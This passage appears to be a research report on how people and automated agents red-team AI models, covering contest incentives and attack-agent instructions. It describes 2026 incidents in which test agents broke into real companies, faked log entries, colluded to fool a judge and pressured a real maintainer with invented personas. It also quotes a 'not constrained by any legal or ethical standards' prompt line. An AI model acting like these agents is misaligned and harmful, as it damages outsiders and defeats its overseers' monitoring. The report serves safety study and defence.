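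Kim and colleagues took more precautions than most organisers describe. They warned people in the recruitment notice and let participants stop at any time and still receive the full $38 payment. Researchers trained in counselling watched each session and were ready to end it. Afterwards they offered a guided breathing exercise, a debriefing and contact details for free counselling.

Ahmad and colleagues call informed consent, fair pay and mental health resources crucial for OpenAI's testers, and note that the risk is greater for marginalised groups. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends limiting testers' exposure to harmful content and offering them recovery services. Gray Swan's general rules from 2025 restrict entry to adults but contain nothing about psychological support. Contestants may need less support than Kim's participants did, because attacking a shopping agent, for example,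 needn't involve the tester's own identity.

Ahmad and colleagues expect automation to reduce the time people spend reviewing unpleasant material, but somebody still has to check the output, as Feffer and colleagues did.

### What prizes reward

Prizes tell contestants what the organiser values. In the spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan divided $171,800 like this:

| Prize | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
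| Rankings by number of successful attacks | $86,000 | 50% |
| Equal payments for each successful attack | $45,000 | 26% |
| First person to make a model fail every task in a round | $25,800 | 15% |
| Finding harmless requests that models wrongly refuse | $10,000 | 6% |
| First successes by newcomers | $5,000 | 3% |

More than nine-tenths of the prize money rewarded either the number of successes or speed. Contestants earned nothing extra for making the same model fail the same task twice, but a trick that worked on ten models counted ten times. A trivial success earned as much as an alarming one. Part of the money came from fixed pools of $15,000, so each success was worth less as the number of successes grew. In Gray Swan's own example, 3,000 successes in a pool would pay $5 each.

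These prizes drew 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents from nearly 2,000 people, and about 62,000 succeeded, according to Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming*. That is roughly 900 attempts per person in a month, and less than $3 of prize money per success. Money can't have been the only attraction. Gray Swan also offered the top ten contestants fast-tracked job interviews, and some people enjoy the work. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer, Kameron Bettridge, who won $10,000 over more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. He started because he found it funny to watch a model fail.

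The spring contest offered no prizes for explaining why an attack worked, judging how much harm it could do, suggesting a fix or showing restraint. A contestant who pauses to check on a straying agent loses time to her rivals, so the threat of a ban has to motivate her to pause because the prize money doesn't. This is an inference from the incentives, not from records of misconduct. Organisers could easily reduce the conflict between competing and checking by stopping the clock for anyone who reports a problem.

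Different prizes encourage different work. In the same contest, contestants seeking prizes for finding wrongful refusals had to submit meaningfully different examples, so they couldn't win by repeating one trick across many models. At DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan offered four $250 prizes for qualities such as elegance and creativity. Judging these qualities takes human time and some taste, which may be why the larger contests mostly count successes.

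Rewarding novelty can also draw attention away from known flaws. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported flaws in two models that anyone could download. A company has good reason to pay for what it doesn't already know, but Weedon points out that the contest put little emphasis on familiar dangers, such as misinformation or unhealthy attachment to chatbots, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI had dealt with the flaws it already knew about. A developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, so an old flaw may matter as much as a new one.

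In spring 2025, Gray Swan told contestants that it didn't train its defences on their attacks. Forbes has since reported that the company uses data from the Arena to train Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful requests and replies, and Shade, an AI agent that continuously attacks customers' systems to find weaknesses.

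## What rules are automated attack agents given?

An attack agent works under the rules written into its instructions and the limits of the software that runs it, since it can't sign a contract, win a prize or lose its place in a contest. Feffer and colleagues found that these rules are often the opposite of those given to people. Organisers frequently tell people what they must not do, while researchers commonly tell agents to disregard ethical and legal limits.

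### Instructions for people and for agents

In their 2026 review of 228 exercises and methods, Feffer and colleagues identified thirteen ways the instructions varied. Five concern the task: how narrowly the risk is defined, how long the instructions are, whether they give examples, whether they define harm, and what kind of system the tester attacks. Six concern working arrangements: the tester's expertise, role, time or query limit, reporting format and incentives, and whether everyone works at the same time. The last two, which matter most for conduct, are the scoring method and the guidelines on what a tester may do.

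Instructions for automated attack agents usually open with a role, such as an expert red-teaming assistant, and then give the goal. Many add a sentence like "You are not constrained by any legal or ethical standards", which comes from an attack method published in 2025. Instructions for people usually open with the goal. Anthropic, for example, asked crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly".

Feffer and colleagues suggest that agents may need such a sentence to overcome their own safety training. A model trained to avoid harm may refuse to write an attack even when the test is legitimate. In the simplest set-ups, the sentence probably does little harm because the agent can only send messages to the target.

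The risk grows when the agent has other tools, such as the email account that the bakery's agent used to trick the baker. An owner who tells the agent that no ethical standard applies means that it may lie to the chatbot, but read literally, the instruction also lets it lie to the baker. A rule that the agent may deceive the chatbot but may not contact anyone else would serve the owner's purpose just as well.

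Instructions can also omit limits without telling the agent to ignore ethics. In summer 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access but did not limit where it could look for the hidden data.

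The contrast between people and agents is not clear-cut. An appendix to the review sorts 20 of the 38 human exercises by whether the organisers restricted the testers' methods, and only four did. But elsewhere the paper describes two of the 16 "unrestricted" exercises, run by Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, as having boundaries or rules of engagement. The count therefore depends on what qualifies as a restriction. Meta asked its crowdworkers to avoid swear words and keep each message to 30 words, rules that do little to protect anyone outside the test. Feffer and colleagues could also study only what organisers had published, and some reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

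Human red-teamers usually learn after an attack whether it counted, but many automated agents receive a score during the attack and use it to choose their next move. A prohibition in the agent's instructions doesn't affect that score unless the judge that assigns it also checks for violations.

### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

To measure how much wording matters, Feffer and colleagues started with five real sets of instructions. Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute wrote three of them, and the fourth came from the South Korean study of prejudice against regional universities. The fifth, credited to Gray Swan, told security professionals how to attack a computer network. It appears to come from the study in Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, in which an agent called ARTEMIS outperformed 90% of the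 human participants.

A small language model rewrote each of five instruction templates for three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy, which includes the misuse of someone's creative work. It named each harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version specified physical harm in general, the middle one loss of life, and the narrowest loss of life through a particular poison. This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each set and aimed them at five targets, including itself. After technical failures, 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks remained for analysis.

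| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / with a specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without examples of attacks or topics | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without definitions of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues think an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, whereas a formal definition of harm may prompt it to refuse. Either could change how alarming a test looks, even if the target stays the same.

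Specific requests succeeded more often than broad ones for some harms and less often for others. Naming a specific form of self-harm produced the highest success rate for psychological harm, 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, broad requests for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, but requests that named the poison succeeded only 5.3% of the time, probably because developers guard such topics closely. A tester who asked only about the poison would overestimate how well GLM-5.2 resists requests for physical harm in general.

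Only the kind of harm and the level of detail were varied experimentally. The examples and definitions came with the original templates, and only two of the five templates had examples. The apparent effects of examples and definitions may therefore come from other features of those templates.

Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with an unnamed leading closed model that they had permission to attack. Using it as the attacker raised success rates, and using it as a target lowered them. The main patterns mostly survived, but two results weaken the case for the importance of wording. The length of the instructions had no statistically significant effect on attacks against the closed model alone. Adding that model as a sixth target also changed how wording compared with the choice of target. With the original five, switching target shifted the odds of success only slightly more than switching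 the kind of harm did. With all six, the published figures imply that the typical shift from switching target rises from a factor of 1.31 to about 5.7. Wording mattered nearly as much as the choice of target in the main experiment largely because the five open models were similarly easy to attack.

The experiment doesn't show how many faults a tester would miss by forbidding an act, because prohibitions were part of the templates and never varied on their own. If the templates contributed roughly equal numbers of attacks, the published averages imply that Anthropic's instructions, which set no boundaries, did about 13 percentage points better than Meta's, which set some. But Anthropic's also gave examples, while Meta's gave definitions, so the boundaries may not have contributed to the difference.

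The rewriting could also change the prohibitions. Gray Swan's template forbade destructive acts such as deleting data. A version rewritten for intellectual property forbade stealing, copying or distributing what the tester found. One resulting attack made a fairly tame request, asking the target to look through leaked code for sensitive information. This suggests that a ban can soften an attack, but one example can't show how often that happens.

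A better test would run the attack with and without a single prohibition and keep everything else the same. The attacker would also need to be able to break the rule. A ban on deleting files has no effect on an agent that can only send text, but a ban on emailing staff might keep the test from finding a real weakness in a company whose employees give away passwords. The owner may still prefer the ban, but she should know what it leaves untested.

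### Three hours against Llama Scout

Agents have made it much easier to run an attack, including for people who know little about how attacks work. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent built by their security company, Dreadnode. The operator types a goal in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack and 450 ways of altering a prompt, runs the attacks, has a model score the replies and writes up the findings. The operator can redirect the agent at any step and overrule the scores.

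In a demonstration, one operator used the agent to attack Llama Scout, a model that Meta released in April 2025. The agent pursued 68 goals through 674 attacks, which took 7,727 attempts and about three hours. The operator described the objectives and reviewed the results, without writing any code. The demonstration used only three kinds of attack, and a full assessment would use more and take days.

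Dreadnode reports that 85% of its 674 attacks succeeded, but its own breakdown lists 401 full successes, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals, which is a success rate of 62% even with the partial successes included. The 85% seems to come from counting findings instead. The attacks produced 573 findings, of which 152 were of low severity. The other 421 match the total number of full and partial successes, so the reported rate appears to count 152 refusals as successes.

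The attacker and the judge were also the same model, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that model wrongly treats a recipe as workable, it may repeat the error when it scores the reply. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated scoring can be biased, and they didn't compare the agent's choices with those of human experts.

The paper's appendix prints some of Llama Scout's most dangerous replies word for word. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that these include malicious code and steps for making chemicals. Dheekonda told the site that he "had not coordinated disclosure with Meta prior to publication" and said the work was mainly for awareness and research. He hadn't checked whether later versions of Llama Scout resist the same attacks.

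In Dreadnode's defence, the attack techniques were already public, and Meta can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. But Meta could have used advance notice to improve its next model or warn companies that were running this one. The defence also doesn't justify printing the replies, which a reader with bad intentions can use without attacking a model.

Feffer and colleagues handled similar material more carefully than Dreadnode did. They also attacked models that anyone could download. When one model's reply included details about making a poison, they cut the published excerpt before the key steps. They kept the full set of attacks and replies private, offered it on request to researchers and the developers' safety teams, and promised to notify the developers of all five models before any release. Dreadnode could have done the same without weakening its argument.

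An agent's speed makes careful disclosure harder. Dreadnode's agent labelled 232 findings critical in an afternoon. A human tester who spends a week on one flaw usually understands it, but an operator who receives hundreds at once may not have read them all. Rules for agents should therefore require a person to check which findings are real before anyone reports them to a developer or publishes them, and should allow time for that work.

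### Anvil against human testers

Anthropic uses an agent called Anvil to attack its own models before release. It published its account of the system in mid-November 2026, and *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reported the details on 13 November. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) had already reported one of the main results on 20 October.

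Anvil runs many separate copies of Claude at once. Researchers can suggest opening strategies, but each copy chooses how to continue based on the target's replies. The copies mainly have to get past classifiers, which are filters that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic compared Anvil with human testers on three kinds of task.

| Task | Human testers | Anvil |
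|---|---|---|
| Getting dangerous biological information | 430 hours over more than seven weeks; a severe breach on one of eight questions and weaker ones on three | 24 to 48 hours to find a serious breach; more severe results than the human testers in 23 of 24 comparisons and equal in one |
| Getting a guarded model to carry out simulated cyberattacks | 11 reported successes in 22 attempted cases, of which two met Anthropic's definition | Success in all 24 cases, each within 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
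| Extracting a model's hidden reasoning | First serious leak after about 102,200 requests and more than 27 hours | First serious leak after 435 requests |

The hours in this table aren't directly comparable. The 430 human hours are total working time, whereas Anvil's 24 to 48 hours seem to be elapsed time, during which many copies of Claude worked in parallel. The number of requests is a fairer measure, and Anvil did better on that too. It needed about 1/235 as many requests as people did to find its first serious leak of hidden reasoning, and in the biological tests it found more severe breaches than people did for the same number of requests.

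The 24 biological comparisons put the same eight questions to three generations of classifier, so they are not 24 independent tests. A trick that works on one question may also help with several others. Unlike Anthropic's previous attack system, Anvil has tools for probing the classifiers' scores. If the human testers had no such tools, part of Anvil's advantage came from better access.

A disagreement over rules explains much of the gap in the cyberattack tests. The human experts reported 11 successes, but in nine of them they had used a less guarded model to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic's definition required the guarded target to do every step. That suits a test of one model's safeguards, but a real attacker could also use a second model, so the nine attempts are still some evidence of the danger to outsiders. The owner needs to decide before the test whether to measure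 the safeguards or the danger, and tell both the people and the agent.

Human testers also contributed more variety. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the attacks on the biological safeguards into 54 strategies. People and Anvil both used 30 of these, people alone used 18, and Anvil alone used six. Anvil's own strategies worked better, with a median score of 0.65 against 0.38 for those that only people had used. But a developer that dropped its human testers could have missed a third of the strategies, and a weak strategy may become strong after somebody improves it.

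Anvil's results appear useful for defence. Anthropic used Anvil to compare successive filters meant to prevent the extraction of hidden reasoning. As the filters improved, the share of a fixed set of attacks that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. The success rate in real traffic also fell, from 33.8% to zero on the model Fable 5.1. Anthropic made other improvements over the same period and doesn't credit Anvil with the whole decline.

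### When the attacker refuses

Anvil depends on a model that will carry out attacks. 智东西 reports that when Anthropic switched on the attacking model's own safeguards, they blocked up to 97% of its sessions, 85% at the first request. An outsider who tried to build the same system on an ordinary Claude account would have little success.

Other researchers have also had attacker models refuse to help with tests. Feffer and colleagues let their small attacker model reason before answering when it rewrote instructions, but had to turn reasoning off for the attacks because it led to refusals. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that some models had refused to put together legitimate tests, which is why Dreadnode chose Moonshot's model for the Llama Scout study. The carefully trained models were the most reluctant, especially on subjects such as self-harm and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

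Refusals can affect defensive work too. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had an agent repair a model that someone had stripped of its safeguards. They left biological and medical questions out of the tests to avoid triggering the safeguards of the models doing the work. The results therefore don't cover one of the areas where a repair would matter most.

Refusal helps restrain people who have no permission to attack a model, because they can't easily use the strongest models as attackers. They can switch to a more compliant model, as Dreadnode did, but may have to accept a weaker one. That matters because Anvil generally succeeds more often when the Claude model behind it is stronger. Dheekonda acknowledges that agents make complex attacks easier for people who lack the skill to assemble them.

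Refusal is a poor rule of conduct inside an authorised test, because agents refuse requests mainly based on their subject. The bakery's agent might refuse to write an insult for a sealed copy of the chatbot, which is within scope and would harm nobody, and then send the baker a polite email under a false name, which is out of scope. An agent also can't easily tell whether the person giving it orders has the owner's permission, since both Dana and a thief could claim to have it.

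Refusals by attack models also leave gaps where tests matter most. A developer that can't find an attack model that will ask about biological weapons will know less about how its own model handles that subject than about how it handles less dangerous ones, such as rude jokes. People can fill some of the gap, but this takes more time and exposes them to more disturbing material. A compliant attack model can also fill some of it, but the tester is then using a model chosen because it does what others refuse to do.

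Developers would do better to lift the refusals for vetted testers and named targets, and keep them for everyone else. Anthropic already does something like this for itself, and Feffer and colleagues got authorised access to a version of a leading model built to write attacks. Smaller testers need similar access, or developers will be the only ones able to test their own models thoroughly.

Testers who turn off a model's refusals must set other limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models involved in that summer's breaches were deliberately running without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks. This was a reasonable way to test what the models could do, but it made the test's other rules more important. The instructions should name the systems the agent may access, and the software around it should block all others, since an agent may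 ignore or misread a written rule.

### The two sets of rules compared

The table sets typical rules for people beside typical rules for agents. Neither column describes every test.

| | People | Attack agents |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The owner or organiser gives it, often with a written scope | The operator has to obtain it; the agent usually has only the operator's word |
| Forbidden acts | Often listed, for instance destroying data or deceiving staff, though many exercises restrict little | Seldom a list; often a statement that no ethical or legal limit applies |
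| Halting | Time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks; security teams may also have to pause if they risk doing harm | A cap on queries, a successful attack or a lack of further progress; sometimes an operator who can step in |
| Incentives | Pay from $38 to $2,000 in published studies, prizes, or an appeal to safety | The judge's score, or training that rewards success |
| Accountability | Disqualification, bans or contractual penalties | None for the agent itself; its operator or developer has to answer for it |

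Most of the agents' stopping rules exist to save money. A cap on queries, for example, limits damage only incidentally. One widely used method stops after 20 queries whether or not any of them caused harm, such as crashing a website.

The professionals who worked under Gray Swan's instructions had a better rule, which required them to pause and ask for explicit permission if an action seemed more likely to cause harm than to provide value. An agent could follow the same rule if it had a way to ask and somebody was there to answer, but that may be difficult to arrange when it is running hundreds of attacks overnight. The operator could make the agent wait until morning, but would lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

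When Feffer and colleagues had a model rewrite those instructions for an agent, at least one version omitted the rule about pausing. It kept the advice to take any questions to "your University contact", although the agent could only write a list of prompts.

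## What happened when attack agents left the bounds of their tests?

In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked parties outside the tests. The testers wanted to know how well the agents could hack computer systems, not AI models. The cases still matter for red-teaming AI models because they show how rules for attack agents fail, and an agent that probes a chatbot may have similar tools and equally loose instructions.

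All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic and AISI ran their tests without the filters that normally block hacking.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back the flag. ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included some impossible exercises, in which the specified weakness didn't let anyone in.

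Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents stuck on impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another's activity on a shared system, and used that system to set up a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July.

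Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that a judge would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that took a shortcut, so they began looking for ways to fool the judge. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined an attack on the platform to look for records showing how the judge worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a judge, and a flag obtained by cheating would have passed.

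METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, because they expected it to help the others cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out. The agents had commands for halting one another, such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, but these were for protecting their shared tools.

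The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Many of the runs ended together around the start of 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. The victims also included a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents ran code on a system this customer had rented and used it to reach the internet.

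METR's account is stronger on why the agents attacked than on why the attack lasted so long. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the damage from the investigation. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, although METR says the report notes any redactions important to its conclusions. The investigators had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

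The transcripts were not fully trustworthy either. About 7% of those METR examined contained faked entries, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes METR found were small trials aimed at the automated judge, not at people, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. A referee who relies on a log therefore needs one the agent can't alter.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

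OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. A small trial could easily miss a failure that rare, but a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect to see it.

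An outside company, Irregular, had built all the exercises involved. Anthropic had set no scope and had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. The connection was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. Claude couldn't reach the fictional company, so it attacked the real one and took passwords and customer data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

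Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library used by programmers worldwide. It needed an email address to open an account there, and to get one it first tried to obtain a phone number, including by looking for money to pay for it. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from it to get into the company's database.

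After failing to reach its own target, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 other potential targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company was unconnected to the exercise and stopped.

PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but otherwise nobody seems to have noticed the intrusions for weeks or months. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected anything.

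The review also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found while gathering transcripts for METR's ongoing independent investigation and reported in September (Anthropic, 2026). In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

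AISI, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

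AISI had told the agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise couldn't be solved within its scope. This can't fully explain why agents strayed, because they also did so in runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

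In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It invented several people to vouch for the code and put pressure on the project's maintainer. When another GitHub user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and substituted a new version, claiming to have corrected an honest mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). The maintainer refused the code. In a separate run, an agent left its account details in public, with instructions, for other agents taking the test, and some later used them.

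AISI's security staff noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, about three days after it began. Nobody was monitoring the test itself as it ran, but general network monitoring had flagged data leaving through Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. Its discovery was much faster than Anthropic's, but it depended on the agent choosing a conspicuous route.

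AISI found no resulting real-world harm, which is true of computers and data, but a volunteer maintainer still had to deal with a campaign of false identities. A member of the public also opened the suspicious code to examine it. That person used a secure environment built for the purpose, a precaution AISI could not have counted on.

### Missing bounds, false beliefs and ignored evidence

The simplest failure was a prompt that set no bounds. Anthropic and AISI both left out a list of permitted targets, which a human tester would expect to find in the rules of engagement. This omission seems to have affected Opus 4.7, which went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic replayed parts of its run with added clues that nobody had authorised it. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents is harder to explain this way, since they recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope.

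The false belief that the tests were isolated contributed to Anthropic's incidents, but less than the company first thought. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. In September, it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. The people running the test were certainly mistaken, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open.

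Anthropic supports the revision with several experiments on Mythos 5. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the run, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. When researchers edited the run to make the simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

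The research model continued the attack in most of the replays, so its earlier decision to stop is less reassuring than it first appeared. Anthropic had originally cited that decision as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models.

In AISI's test, nobody had told Mythos 5 that it lacked internet access, so a false statement about isolation can't explain its behaviour. The agent wrote in its reasoning, which AISI published and iTnews quotes, that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it still treated the maintainer as part of the exercise.

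Blocked or impossible tasks recur in these incidents. OpenAI's agents had exercises with no solution, two of the Claude models couldn't reach their intended targets, and some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the only way forward was out of scope. A human contractor who found the practice network switched off would probably phone the client, but an agent rewarded for finding the flag has more reason to look for another way in, particularly if it has nobody to ask.

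Poor supervision let these failures continue. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes, including one at Meta, where a model accidentally given internet access exploited a weakness at another company. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. Monitoring could have cut an intrusion from days to minutes, though it would not have made the agents behave better.

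### Telling the agent that the target was real

AISI re-examined its own incident to find out whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. It announced the results on 23 October (AISI, 2026), and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its full history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program imitating the internet so that nothing could reach the outside world. In separate copies, they asked the model directly whether the attack would be in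 scope and whether it would harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues rightly stress that three attacks despite an explicit prohibition are worrying. But the prohibition also stopped 22 of the 25 attacks, after 16 statements of fact had stopped none. This may be the study's most useful result for anyone writing rules for an agent. The prohibition appeared in the summary, where it contradicted the agent's existing plan. The same words might work better in the original instructions, though the experiment didn't test that.

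Other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Of the seven models in this part of the study, all but Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them.

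The researchers also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. They gave each model a named target it was allowed to attack and a record of failed attempts to break into it. Even with a permitted target, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account.

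The low figures for newer Claude models may understate the risk, because those models often wrote that they might be in a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Results also vary between scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded attempted attacks by Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 1% and 0.3% of runs, but in Anthropic's own simulation, where the task could only be solved by going out of scope, both took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, and Mythos 5 about 80%. The two studies counted different acts, so the difference between their results doesn't mean that either is wrong, but neither figure should reassure a tester about to connect one of these models to the internet.

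Anthropic also replayed AISI's incident. From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but no one can use this to make a test safe in advance, because testers often run a test to find out how a new model will behave.

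### The rules adopted afterwards

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", Reuters reported. On 31 August, it announced that the tests had resumed and published a set of practices. Anthropic says it follows these practices itself, and it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to them. Customers who use its ordinary, safeguarded models are exempt.

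| Anthropic's rule | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default; check the isolation before every evaluation | The open connection in Anthropic's own incidents | An agent that breaks out, as OpenAI's did; tests that need the internet, like AISI's |
| Before the test, have the model try to escape, under close human supervision | Holes that the testers don't know about | Holes that only a longer run, or many agents working together, would find |
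| Confirm that the exercise has a solution | Impossible tasks that push agents to look elsewhere | Agents that stray even when they could succeed |
| State the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt | Prompts that set no bounds | Agents that recognise a limit and ignore it |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live; alert a human and end the exercise if it leaves its scope | Intrusions that nobody notices for days or months | A monitor that believes the agent's excuses; harm done before the halt |

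The rule on scope says testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a bakery owner tells her attack agent that the shop's phone is disconnected, and the agent then finds a dialling tone, it has no instruction against making a call. An instruction not to phone anyone would still apply. AISI's replay supports this advice, since the prohibition worked far better than the statements of fact. The prompt should also forbid everything outside the list of targets, because Mythos 5 often strayed when it had only been told what it could attack.

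The rule on solvable exercises is difficult to follow for the hardest tests. METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether a weakness can be used to break in, which is how the impossible tasks got into ExploitGym. A tester who used only exercises that somebody had already solved would learn less about what the newest models can do. Testers could instead let an agent report that a task seems impossible and give it credit for being right. Anthropic's published practices don't include this, although the incident with Opus 4.6 suggests that an agent needs a working way to give up.

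Live monitoring depends on the evidence the monitor has and how it assesses that evidence. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reviews an agent's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. A monitor that also watches network traffic has evidence that the agent didn't write. Anthropic says that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, but it has not yet published a test of them against an agent that is trying to deceive them.

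A monitor that only calls a human could be too slow. AISI needed up to an hour to shut everything down after its alert, and Mythos 5's package on PyPI reached 15 systems in about the same time. Anthropic's monitor for its own tests blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts someone. The practices for outside testers require them to end the exercise but don't explicitly require them to block the action first. Outside testers should meet the stricter standard, because all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in exercises that an outside company had built.

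AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Before resuming, it tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. By 1 October, it had resumed most of its testing. AISI had already promised in its incident report to require testers to justify internet access each time. This addresses the decision that made the incident possible, while still allowing a connection for tests that need one.

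The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also tells organisations to rehearse an emergency shutdown and to make sure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test. A rehearsal would show whether the shutdown works, but someone must still decide when to use it. Anthropic's practices don't include such a drill, but for tests that need the internet, the company says it will work with the testers to establish whether they can reliably stop a model that goes out of bounds.

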